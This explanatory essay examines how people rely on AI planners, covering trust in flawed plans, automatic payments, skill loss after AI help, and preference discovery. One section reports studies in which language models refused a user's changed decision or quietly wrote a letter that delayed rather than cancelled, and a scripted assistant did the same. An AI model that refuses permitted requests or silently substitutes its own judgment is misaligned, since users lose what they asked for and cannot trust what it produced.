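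In the currency task, the user wanted to make two exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step in two. Most left it alone, but some split it, so this group succeeded more often than people who couldn't edit. In the alarm task, the plan was already right, and people who edited it made it worse. The plan in the Japan task was also right, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people needed to watch what it did.

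Involving people didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. Of those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted each of the three flawed ones. Across all six tasks, people's trust matched the plan's quality about half the time in every group. Editing and correcting also took more mental effort and left people less confident.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the user had asked for. They counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even though one of the flawed plans, for paying off a credit card, still led to the right result 78 percent of the time without any help. The currency plan, however, never worked unless someone edited it, and at least 80 percent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

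The participants also had little reason to check the plans carefully. Each correct result earned them a 5p bonus, equal to about 22 seconds' pay at the study's rate of £8.10 an hour. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. A current model would write better plans, but its remaining mistakes would not necessarily be easier to see.

If Owen could catch only one mistake in ten, a check would be worth just 50p even after his job change (0.1 × 0.1 × £50). Under the rule, he would not check, even though the planner's mistakes cost him £5 a week. He would do better to find a planner whose mistakes are easier to see, such as one that prompts him to check particular items, or to stop using a planner.

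### When the planner holds on to an old plan

Owen's planner went wrong because his circumstances changed, but a planner that remembers its user can also go wrong when the user changes their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six language models talk with a simulated company founder for ten turns about taking the company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Of the 90 responses, 9 did what the founder wanted. In 45 the model withheld or refused the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the plan to go public.

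The earlier conversation seems to have caused much of this kind of resistance. In another scenario, about whether to rehire a senior technical employee, five of the models wrote all 130 requested messages when there was no earlier conversation. After a conversation that favored the opposite decision, the six models withheld 73 of 270 messages.

Yang then tested whether people notice. In an experiment with 360 Americans, participants made an imaginary $10,000 investment and used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter supporting it. Later they decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 of those 60 sent it.

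Some of them may have been happy with it, since 34 of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. Even among people who had received the correct letter, 43 percent said they now preferred to suspend. The other 11 of the 45 still wanted to cancel, so they had sent a letter that contradicted their decision. Yang asked about their wishes only after they had sent it, so nobody knows how many had noticed the change. But they rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than one that did as they asked.

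Other participants had an assistant that objected openly or asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Only 47 to 61 percent of them sent a letter, compared with 88 percent of those whose assistant complied, but every letter they sent was the one they had asked for. Open disagreement discourages some people from following through, but it leaves the decision with them, whereas a quiet substitution can take it away.

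Suppose Colleen tells her planner to stop saving for the car and put the money toward her credit card. A planner with a year of messages about the car might cut the savings transfer from $200 to $100 instead of ending it. The new budget would look reasonable, and she would approve it if that were all she checked. She would more easily notice the remaining $100 transfer by comparing the budget with her request.

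### What automatic payments do to attention

People who stop checking an automated system can end up worse off even when it makes no mistakes. Sexton (2015) found in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* that households used 4.0 percent more electricity after enrolling in automatic payment, and businesses up to 8.1 percent more. A related scheme that lets low-income customers pay the same amount every month raised their use by 6.7 percent. Sexton's explanation is that people who no longer have to look at their bills act as if electricity were cheaper than it is.

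The data covered customers of a South Carolina utility from 1994 to 2010, according to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015). Sexton compared customers' use before and after they enrolled in automated payment with the use of customers who did not enrol. People chose whether to enrol, so some may have enrolled when they moved to a larger home or had a baby. The billing records also don't show who had stopped reading the bills.

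If Colleen's bill were $150 a month, using 4 percent more electricity would cost her $6. That isn't all wasted, since she gets the electricity, but she might have turned the heating down if she had seen the price. The checking rule counts only the errors she would catch, so it leaves out how seeing a correct bill can help her decide how much to use.

Losing sight of a credit card balance can be expensive. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021) studied cardholders who set up automatic payment of the minimum due. This protects them from late fees if they forget to pay. But many had occasionally made larger repayments too, and they neglected to make these once the minimum was automatic.

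Suppose Colleen used to forget one payment a year, which cost her a $30 late fee. She also paid an extra $200 in January and another $200 in July, when she noticed how much she owed. Automatic minimum payments save her the $30. But if they also make her forget the two extra payments, then at 24 percent interest she pays about $48 more on the first $200 and $24 more on the second by the end of the year. Overall she loses about $42, and she still owes the $400 she would have paid off.

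That is close to what Sakaguchi, Stewart and Gathergood found. In an earlier version of their study, they estimated that the extra interest was two to three times the late fees avoided, and that the missing repayments accounted for 12 percent of all credit card interest. The later estimate was about 8 percent, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Default Minimum Payments Lead to More Credit Card Debt* (2023). People who usually paid in full did not have this problem, since they could automate the full payment and almost never pay a late fee again.

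According to Chicago Booth, the 20 percent of British cardholders who use automatic minimum payments pay 43 percent of all card interest and fees. Inattention may not account for all of that share, because people who can't afford more than the minimum would owe a lot of interest anyway.

Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *The semblance of success in nudging consumers to pay down credit card debt*, report a field experiment that hid the option to automatically pay exactly the minimum. After six months, 23 percent fewer cardholders were paying only the minimum, but their debts had not fallen significantly. Many had chosen an automatic payment only slightly above the minimum. Others did not set up automatic payments, and more of them missed a payment. Cardholders who automated a slightly higher amount still had no need to look at their balance, so the experiment does not show whether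 they would have repaid more if they had looked.

An AI planner could avoid this loss by making the occasional larger payments itself, if Colleen gave it permission and told it how much she could spare. Forgetting the balance would then do her little harm, as long as she remembered to update the instruction when her income changed.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and abandon a planner that plans better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm's forecasts after seeing how it performed, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They also forgave a person's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's.

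Owen could fall into this if he ignored the rule and checked every plan. At the planner's error rate of 2 percent, he would have a 57 percent chance of catching at least one mistake within a year. If he then went back to planning his own bills and got them wrong in 10 percent of weeks, his expected losses would rise from £1 a week to £5. He can learn very little from one mistake about whether the planner is worse than he is. He would also need to count his own mistakes, which most people don't record.

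Earlier research cited by He and colleagues suggests that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change what it produces. But in He and colleagues' own study, this control also let participants spoil the good alarm plan. If Colleen can edit everything in her planner, she may keep using it, but if she changes the parts that were right, she may have a worse week than with a planner she couldn't edit.

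### Agreeing with the planner's reasons

How a planner justifies its advice may also affect whether people rely on it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people in Britain and the United States fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the first chatbot advised going, saying that being there shows you care. The second also advised going, but said it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third advised staying home, saying that caring for a friend also means not wearing yourself out.

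Participants most often wanted to ask the third kind of chatbot, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the one that matched both their values and the favoured decision and 29 percent for the one that matched only the decision. They may have wanted to hear an alternative based on their own values. But the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do, so some may simply have agreed with the third chatbot's recommendation.

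The preference faded when participants considered giving the same advisers new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants. Participants also refused all three advisers more often as the adviser's role grew, from 12 percent of the time when they only had to consult one, to 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six situations, but the drafting tasks were different. People with stronger priorities among their values were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

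These choices between advisers were for imaginary tasks, so they don't show whether people who like an adviser's reasons check its work less. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's judgment made people examine its reasoning less closely. If the same happens with budgets, a planner that knows what Colleen cares about could lead her to check its plans less closely without making them any more accurate. The planner might tell her that saving $705 a month would buy the car sooner and let her visit her brother at weekends. She may find that a good reason to save, but she still has to add up the caps to find out whether the plan saves $705.

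## What happens to planning skill without practice

Colleen has to know how a budget works to see that a savings target doesn't add up. She learned this from years of using a spreadsheet she no longer opens. Whether she keeps the skill probably depends on which parts of planning she has stopped doing.

### Which parts of planning a person can stop doing

Planning a week or a month takes at least five abilities. The table shows how Colleen practised each one with her diary and spreadsheet, and the lowest level of delegation at which she can stop practising it.

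| Ability | How Colleen practised it | Level at which she can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing slippage | She saw on the 20th that she had spent the month's restaurant money | Inform |
| Remembering intentions | She paid the credit card on the 12th | Inform, if the planner sends reminders |
| Estimating | She allowed six hours for an accounting assignment | Advise |
| Ranking | She put the course ahead of overtime | Advise |
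| Revising | She moved a missed study evening to Saturday | Propose and wait for approval |

Colleen could keep practising by making her own estimate before she reads the planner's advice. But a planner that acts by itself may rearrange her week before she knows that anything is behind schedule, which leaves her nothing to practise on.

Nobody seems to have measured these five abilities in people who use an AI planner. The closest evidence on estimating and revising comes from tests of how well people handle fractions, puzzles and chess after AI help. Researchers have also tested how well people remember their intentions when reminders fail.

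### Fractions and reading after the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The model already had the solutions, so people in this group could type "answer?" and copy the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

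The second experiment repeated this with 667 people. The third gave 201 people practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table compares the groups on the last three problems. The effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | Solved: AI group, control group | Effect size | Skipped: AI group, control group | Effect size |
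|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57%, 74% | 0.45 | 20%, 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, repeated | 71%, 77% | 0.20 | 10%, 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 76%, 89% | 0.42 | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

Only one difference could easily be due to chance, the one in how often people skipped problems in the repeated experiment. But the first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone on fractions beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

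In that experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. Copying may explain the lower score, but the people who copied may also have been less motivated to begin with. Those who ignored the AI solved 89 percent, although they had worked without it just as the control group had, so they were probably more motivated or better at fractions from the start.

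Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterwards, so the loss may have disappeared by the next day. A longer school trial of roughly 1,000 high-school students suggests that some loss can last. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in an exam without it.

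### Thinking before asking for help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether people keep thinking for themselves while help is available. The 124 participants, all American graduates, solved puzzles by arranging six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. They first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could click for help, and each click revealed where one object belonged. Everyone then worked alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one of these two groups and 0.18 in the other.

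People in all three groups got faster. Those who never had help placed 1.95 more correct objects per minute in the last phase than in the first, compared with 1.66 more for those with expensive help and 1.32 more for those with cheap help. We would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

The researchers then estimated each person's gain in ability from their accuracy and speed. On average they found

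gain = 0.67 − 0.53·(initial ability) + 0.125·(solo share),

where solo share is the part of the time someone worked on a puzzle before first asking for help, and both it and initial ability count as zero for an average person. One more minute of solo work, out of the 20, went with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers in the last phase. The number of requests made no difference once the model allowed for initial ability. Someone who thinks for a while and then asks three times may therefore learn more than someone who asks once, immediately.

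This result is fragile. The plausible range for the solo-share effect is 0.002 to 0.246, so the effect may be close to zero. People also chose for themselves how long to think. An earlier puzzle study, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that heavy AI users fell behind comparable people, while light users kept up with people who had no AI.

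In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people worked on positions from the board games Connect Four and Othello with help from GPT-5.5, then played related positions alone. People who had explained their thinking to the chatbot tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who had asked it for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Participants brought these habits with them, so the results don't show whether telling someone to think aloud would help them plan better alone.

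### Help on demand in chess

A chess experiment provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned students to different kinds of help. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani trained more than 200 chess-club students for 12 weeks. The training app, described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, alerted all students when a position contained an important move, without revealing the move. If a student missed it, the app showed and explained it. One group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

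INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students who could press a button for AI help improved by 30 percent, while those without the button improved by 64 percent. Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They knew this was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," Knowledge at Wharton reported. The gap in improvement remained when the researchers tested the students again weeks later.

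Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. It did less harm to students who already spent more hours on chess each week, but they still learned less than similar students without it. Most of the harm came from requests about positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. Requests about trivial or hopeless positions did little harm. For Colleen, the harmful requests might be about fitting her course around a busy month, rather than about when the rent is due.

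Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said it made the training less rewarding. Some of the gap may come from playing less. Both groups also had AI tips, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI help and can't show how much the students would have learned without any AI help.

The alerts resemble the lowest level of delegation, at which a planner only informs, while the button gives advice. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) found a similar difference when people had to pick which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. When a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why, people chose better but did no better on later questions without it. They also learned nothing measurable when they chose first and then saw the recommendation. But when they saw only the explanation, such as that avocados contain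 a lot of fat, they chose better and also learned. A planner that tells Colleen her car insurance is due in March may therefore keep her better at estimating than one that tells her to put aside $100 a month.

### What people remember when reminders fail

Intention offloading means using something outside your head, such as a calendar alert or an umbrella left by the door, to remember something you intend to do. Research on it is the closest to what a calendar assistant does. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people drag numbered circles off a screen and must remember to drag certain ones to a different side. They can rely on memory or move those circles toward the correct side in advance as a reminder. In one experiment, people forgot roughly 45 percent of the time when they relied on memory and roughly 5 percent of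 the time when they used reminders.

The researchers also tested whether people set too many reminders, by awarding fewer points for circles remembered that way. Suppose someone remembers 55 percent of the circles unaided and earns 10 points for each, an average of 5.5 points per circle. If reminders never fail, this person should use them when a circle remembered with a reminder earns 6 points, but not when it earns 5. Younger adults tend to use reminders even when they would earn more by relying on memory. They underrate their own memory, dislike the effort of remembering, and tend to keep using whichever method they used before. Older adults did not have this bias in one study, and in another they overrated their memory and set too few reminders to make up for their forgetting.

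Setting more reminders than necessary is often sensible, because dismissing an extra alarm takes a few seconds, while forgetting a bill means a late fee. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 students in Portugal to email a researcher two days later at 7 p.m. Of those who relied on memory, 37 percent sent the email on time, compared with 84 percent of those who set a reminder. When students scheduled the email to send automatically, 92 percent arrived on time, which is not clearly better than with a reminder. Students who relied on memory thought about the task about six times over the two days, compared with roughly three times for the others.

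Relying on reminders saves attention, but it can leave people unprepared if a reminder never comes. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) tested this with 320 students, who memorised pairs of words. When the first word of a pair appeared during another task, they had to press a key and type the second. In one session, two of the three groups got reminders that always worked. Before the next session, the researchers told one of these groups that reminders were certain to appear and the other that there was a 50 percent chance. They then withheld the reminders from some students in both groups.

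| What students expected | Correct when reminders came | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| A certain reminder | 76% | 15% |
| A 50 percent chance | 75% | 21% |
| No reminder | | 29% |

Students who trusted the reminders completely did worst without them, though Dupre and Ball call the evidence for this drop weak. Trusting a reminder can still be the better choice. If it works a fraction r of the time, a student who trusts it completely gets 76r + 15(1 − r) percent right. That is more than the 29 percent from memory when r is above 14/61, or about 23 percent, and most calendars are far more reliable than that.

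Gilbert and colleagues also describe an experiment in which using reminders did not make people's unaided memory worse afterwards, at least in the short term. The results may differ because Dupre and Ball's students were expecting help, so they had probably not bothered to memorise the words rather than lost the ability to memorise. In that case, Colleen would cope much better with a week without her planner if she knew about it in advance.

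### Does delegation feed on itself?

A good AI planner could become harder to give up over time. Each plan that works makes the planner look more reliable and Colleen's own judgement less worth using, so she hands over more of her planning. She then gets less practice, which makes planning alone harder and the planner look even better by comparison.

Researchers have tested several links in this loop separately. When reminders work, people do seem to put less effort into remembering. In Dupre and Ball's first session, students with reminders thought about their intentions as often as students without reminders. The students with reminders thought about their intentions less often only in the second session, after the reminders had worked and the researchers had promised more. Low confidence also increases delegation. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, the researchers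 praised some people and told others there was "room for improvement" after the same performance. People who became more confident set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better.

People who delegate also tend to keep delegating. Participants whom researchers had required to use reminders kept using them once they had a choice, and the chess students asked for more and more help. The evidence from fractions and chess also supports the idea that getting easy answers makes people perform worse when they work without help.

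No one has tested whether weaker performance leads people to delegate more, which would complete the loop. It may not, because people may not notice that they have got worse. In the puzzle study, people's results while using the AI overstated how well they would later do alone. If Colleen takes credit for her planner's budgets, she will become more confident in her own planning, and might delegate less. Liu and colleagues suggest another way that using AI could lead to more delegation, though they did not test it. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, doing them yourself may start to feel slow, which would make delegation more attractive whatever you think of your ability.

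Economic theory is also inconclusive. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a junior researcher for whom AI makes success more likely at a low level of skill but prevents learning by doing. In the model, access to AI can make people worse off even if they never use it, because resisting the temptation takes effort. But it can also lead them to acquire more skill than they would have without it.

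### Does it matter if the skill fades?

Colleen may never have to plan alone again. If so, losing the skill would do her little harm, and she could work on her accounting course instead of practicing planning. Gilbert and colleagues make a similar case for reminders. They think fears about long-term harm rest on short-term evidence, and that people who avoid reminders in order to exercise their memory give up a very effective tool.

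The argument is stronger if people put the saved effort to good use. In Dupre and Ball's study, students who expected a guaranteed reminder were thinking about the task in front of them at about 76 percent of the moments when the researchers asked, compared with about 50 percent for students who expected no reminder. In the email experiment, however, students who had scheduled the email remembered no more of a news report they watched just afterwards than the other students did. They didn't know they would be tested on the report, so they had little reason to give it their spare attention.

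An outage is the least serious problem. If the planner failed when Colleen had ten things to do, she would remember one or two of them at Dupre and Ball's rates, instead of about three if she had never relied on it. She would complete one or two fewer tasks in a week with an outage, but she completes several more in every normal week. A printed list of due dates would remove most of the risk.

Changing providers takes more skill. A new planner can read Colleen's old transactions, but it won't have her rules, such as keeping Fridays free for her brother and never moving a medical appointment. ChatGPT lets users view what it has stored about their finances, so she could copy some of this to the new planner. She has to remember the rest of her decisions and the reasons for them.

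When one partner in a couple handles the money, the other faces a similar problem after a separation or a death. Ward and Lynch (2017) found that the partner in charge becomes more financially knowledgeable over time, while the other does not. McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?* reports that the two usually start out with about equal knowledge, and that the job tends to go to whoever dislikes it least and does fewer other chores. When the researchers asked partners to choose a car loan or an investment fund alone, the less involved ones chose worse, even though they could read expert information first. Those who had handed over the most responsibility for the longest were the least likely to read it.

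People who dislike financial information may both hand over the job and skip the reading, so delegation may not explain all of this. But in another part of the research, people in new couples learned more about money after the researchers falsely told them that their partner was bad with it, which suggests that people learn what they think they will need. Colleen can replace a planner far more easily than a husband, but she would still have to judge whether the new planner was good.

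Her circumstances could also change. If she moved to night shifts, last year's calendar would no longer show when she can study. The planner could make new estimates once she told it about the change, so she wouldn't need to estimate well herself. But she would need to notice that the plan no longer fits her life, which is one of the first abilities a planner can take over.

The argument is weakest for the skill of judging a plan. Owen, the nurse in Leeds, had good reason to check his planner after his job change, as long as he could spot its mistakes. If his skill fades until he spots fewer than one in five, a check is worth less than the £1 his time costs, and he would be right to stop checking. Nobody has measured how fast this skill fades or how much practice would maintain it.

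Colleen can probably lose her memory for due dates and most of her arithmetic skill without much harm, but she still needs to remember that the caps in a budget have to add up to the promised saving, and why she set them.

### From puzzles to personal planning

Most of these studies measured how fast people learn something new. The chess students improved in both groups, and so did nearly everyone in the logic-puzzle study. The results are therefore more worrying for a nineteen-year-old who has never made a budget than for Colleen, who made them for years. Liu and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to showing a loss of existing skill. People who had copied answers scored 11 points lower at the end than at the start, while the control group stayed level. But they had chosen to copy, and had done so for only a few minutes.

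Planning may also be harder to learn from practice than chess. The chess app showed students immediately whether they had found the right move. Colleen won't know until June whether her study plan worked, and even then she can't tell whether another plan would have worked better. The Canadian students who handed in their theses late had years of experience with deadlines, and people in the British debt trial improved only slightly after six problems without help. If planning alone teaches people so little about estimating, they may not lose much when they stop.

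The memory research probably transfers better. The email experiment took place in students' ordinary lives, and *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* found that the circle task predicted, only weakly, who would remember a real task during the following week.

A direct test would take people who want an AI planner and randomly assign some to wait a year while the rest start using one. Everyone would then plan a month without the AI. Researchers could compare people's estimates with what they spent and finished, and count the bills they forgot. Ranking priorities would be harder to score because, unlike the fraction problems and puzzles, it has no answer key. For example, researchers couldn't mark Colleen's judgment of how many Fridays with her brother a car is worth as right or wrong.

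## How people find out what they want by choosing

Colleen can be mistaken about her own priorities, even though nobody else can judge them right or wrong. She might put the car ahead of her evenings out, buy it, and find that she misses the evenings. With her spreadsheet, she made choices like this every month and lived with the results. If a planner makes those choices for her, she may lose some of the experience that would have corrected her.

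### Do preferences exist before people choose?

Economists usually assume that people have preferences and reveal them by choosing. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) proposed a more cautious version, the discovered preference hypothesis. In this version, people have consistent preferences but need experience before their choices reflect them. On this view, Colleen already likes or dislikes studying before work, but has to try it for a few mornings to find out which. Cooke (2017) likewise argues that a realistic model of uncertain tastes has to let people learn by consuming things.

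Some psychologists doubt that people always have existing preferences to discover. In *Knowing What You Want* (republished online in 2011), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called it an "article of faith" that careful questioning brings out values people already hold. On complex and unfamiliar issues, people may not know what they want, and small changes in a question can change their answer. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), Bettman, Luce and Payne argued that because people can process only so much information, they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them while choosing, in ways that depend on the task.

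Suppose Colleen gets a raise of $200 a month. If her planner asks how much of it she wants to save, she might say $120. If it asks how much she wants to spend, she might also say $120. At least one of these answers is a mistake if she already had a preference, but if she constructs her preferences when asked, she may have had no answer before the question.

A planner that chooses for Colleen could therefore influence what she comes to want, as well as delay her discoveries. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that preferences and behaviour shape each other. They don't object to every change in preferences, but they argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. Colleen might be glad to become a keen swimmer, but not if her planner made her one by hiding the alternatives.

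Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences when something is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. For example, a man buying his first stroller can't tell whether he wants a heavy one, which might be steadier, or a light one, which might be easier to steer, while a mother who has owned a heavy stroller looks only at light ones.

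They tested this with unpleasant noises, which hardly anyone has practice in choosing. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points, and the points determined most of the pay of the 84 students who took part. At first, some students only read descriptions of the noises, and others also heard the noises. The remaining students chose between two noises 20 times, each time listening to the one they had picked. In half of the choice conditions, the choices were easy because one noise earned fewer points and was otherwise identical. In the other half, students faced trade-offs, such as whether to endure a louder noise for 0.40 points instead of 0.15.

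All the students then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Those who had faced real trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest. In two further experiments, making a choice and making choices repeatedly also led to more stable preferences. Colleen has very little to weigh if a planner gives her one finished budget. If it puts a sensible budget next to an obviously bad one, she makes a choice, but it is an easy one.

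A stable preference may still be poorly informed. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish between discovering a taste, acquiring one, and forming a habit. A habit can change what people feel like doing without changing what they prefer. If Colleen still swims every Tuesday after a year, any of the three could explain it.

### What people can't learn from paired experiences

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model someone who learns their tastes from experiences that a company, an app or a government has arranged. Each experience gives the person

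u = α + Σ x_i·β_i + ε,

where α is a known baseline, x_i is the amount of activity i, β_i is the activity's unknown value to the person, and ε is luck, such as the weather or a bad mood. The person looks back over all past experiences and finds the values that fit them best. How well this works depends less on how many experiences there were than on how they varied together.

Suppose Colleen's planner always books her Tuesday swim with her friend Dana, because both of them are free then. The evening is worth 10 points more to her than staying at home. Leaving luck aside, all she learns is that

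swimming + Dana's company = 10.

Colleen values her Tuesday swim with Dana at 10 points, but she can't tell how much of that comes from swimming and how much from Dana's company. Swimming could be worth 3 and Dana's company 7, or the other way around. She could even dislike swimming by 2 points and enjoy Dana's company by 12. Because she always swims with Dana, she learns no more about this from a hundred Tuesdays than from one. Then Dana catches a cold and Colleen swims alone. She values that evening at 3, so she learns that Dana's company is worth 7.

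Until then, Colleen could easily have held a false belief without noticing. Suppose she had assumed that swimming and Dana's company were worth 5 points each. Her two errors cancel, so every Tuesday is worth the 10 points she expected. The mistake starts to matter when Dana moves away. Colleen would then turn down a Tuesday drawing class worth 4 points and keep swimming, because she thinks swimming is worth 5. Della Lena and colleagues show that a company that knew its customers' errors could deliberately choose combinations that keep those errors in place.

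Real evenings also vary by luck. Suppose luck typically moves an evening's score by 2 points in either direction. After 50 Tuesdays swimming with Dana and one swimming alone, Colleen's estimate for swimming would typically be off by 2 points, and her estimate for Dana's company by 2.02. Another 50 Tuesdays with Dana would reduce the error for Dana's company only to 2.01 and leave the error for swimming unchanged. Three more swims alone instead would cut the errors to 1 point for swimming and 1.04 for Dana's company.

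Trying only one of two activities on its own also isn't enough if they affect each other. Suppose dinner with Dana is worth 5 points to Colleen, swimming alone is worth 3, and the two together are worth 10, which is 2 more than their sum. If Colleen has tried only the combination and swimming alone, she will subtract 3 from 10 and value Dana's company at 7. That figure is right for deciding whether to invite Dana to the pool, but too high for deciding whether to meet her just for dinner. To learn all three values, Colleen needs to try each activity alone and both together.

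Della Lena and colleagues use films to illustrate the problem, with actors standing for activities and box-office earnings for the value of the experience. In their data, Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint of the Harry Potter series appeared in exactly the same films, so the earnings can't be used to separate their contributions. Estimates can also change through chains of co-stars. When *Thor: Ragnarok*, with Cate Blanchett, came out, the model's estimate rose for Samuel L. Jackson and fell for Leonardo DiCaprio and Robert Downey Jr., although the model did not count those three in the film's cast.

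People learn most slowly when a provider keeps repeating the combinations that are already most common. The best next step is to vary whatever has varied least so far. For Colleen, that means swimming without Dana or seeing Dana without swimming. In the long run, a person learns fastest by trying each activity alone and equally often, although few people would want to live that way.

In the model, people remember everything and make no statistical errors, which probably exaggerates how well they learn. But the model also reduces each evening to a single number, whereas Colleen can notice halfway through a length that the water is cold and she would rather be talking to Dana. People can probably separate some paired experiences by paying attention to them, which makes the problem less severe than the equation implies.

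### Why a planner may never try anything new

Anyone who chooses repeatedly has to balance exploitation, picking the best option known so far, against exploration, trying something that might be better. A planner that always picks the option with the highest expected value never explores for its own sake, which can be a serious mistake.

Suppose Colleen spends her Thursdays at a pub quiz that is reliably worth 6 points to her. She has never sung in a choir. There is a one in four chance she would love it and get 9 points an evening, and a three in four chance she would get only 3. The choir's expected value is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.5 points, so her planner books the quiz.

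She would lose 1.5 points on average by trying the choir once. But if she loved it, she would gain 3 points every Thursday afterwards, so her expected gain is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points per remaining Thursday. The trial is worthwhile if more than two Thursdays remain. Over a year, with 51 Thursdays left after the trial, her average net gain would be about 37 points. Even if she needed five evenings to tell whether she liked singing, the trial would be worthwhile with more than ten Thursdays left.

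If an AI planner books quizzes for a user and never books the choir, neither she nor the planner has any evidence of whether she would like the choir. After a year, a calendar full of quizzes will only seem to confirm the planner's choice.

People make the same mistake without a planner. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online experiment with fictitious goods. The researchers set each good's value to the participants, who started with only rough guesses. Participants eventually learned most of these values, but not all, and they tried new goods less and less often.

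*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) shows that people's choices can become stable before they have found what they would like best. People are less likely to learn their tastes if they are impatient, dislike risk or have little money, or if an option is rare, expensive or unappealing at first. They also tend to become too pessimistic about whatever they haven't tried, because people who overrate an activity try it and correct their estimate, while those who underrate it stay away and remain mistaken.

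A planner could help Colleen try things out. It can find a choir, fit four rehearsals around her shifts, and suggest going back after a disappointing first evening. But she and the planner may not get the same information from an experiment. If it moves her study time to the morning and she leaves it there, the planner can infer that she accepts mornings, but she finds out whether she likes them only if she pays attention to how they feel.

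### Asking, showing and explaining

Planners can also help people form preferences before they try anything. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents ask too many questions that their users don't yet know how to answer. Their model of users, COPREF, divides the features of a product into three types:

- *Search features* are ones people can state a preference about when someone asks, such as price.
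- *Experience features* are ones they need to see examples of, such as a neckline.
- *Credence features* are ones they need an explanation of, such as the difference between two fabrics.

The amount Colleen can spare each month may be a search feature. Whether she prefers one long study session or three short ones may be an experience feature. How much of a car insurance claim she should pay herself (the deductible) is probably a credence feature until someone explains how it affects the premium.

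To test whether people's preferences divide up like this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could say what they wanted, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44 percent asked for both kinds of help. Participants could state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent after reading an explanation. Almost every feature fell into different types for different people, so a planner can't use one fixed list of what to ask and what to explain.

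The study shows that "I don't know" is often a temporary answer. It counted any preference participants wrote down, so it doesn't show whether they would have been happy with the sweater.

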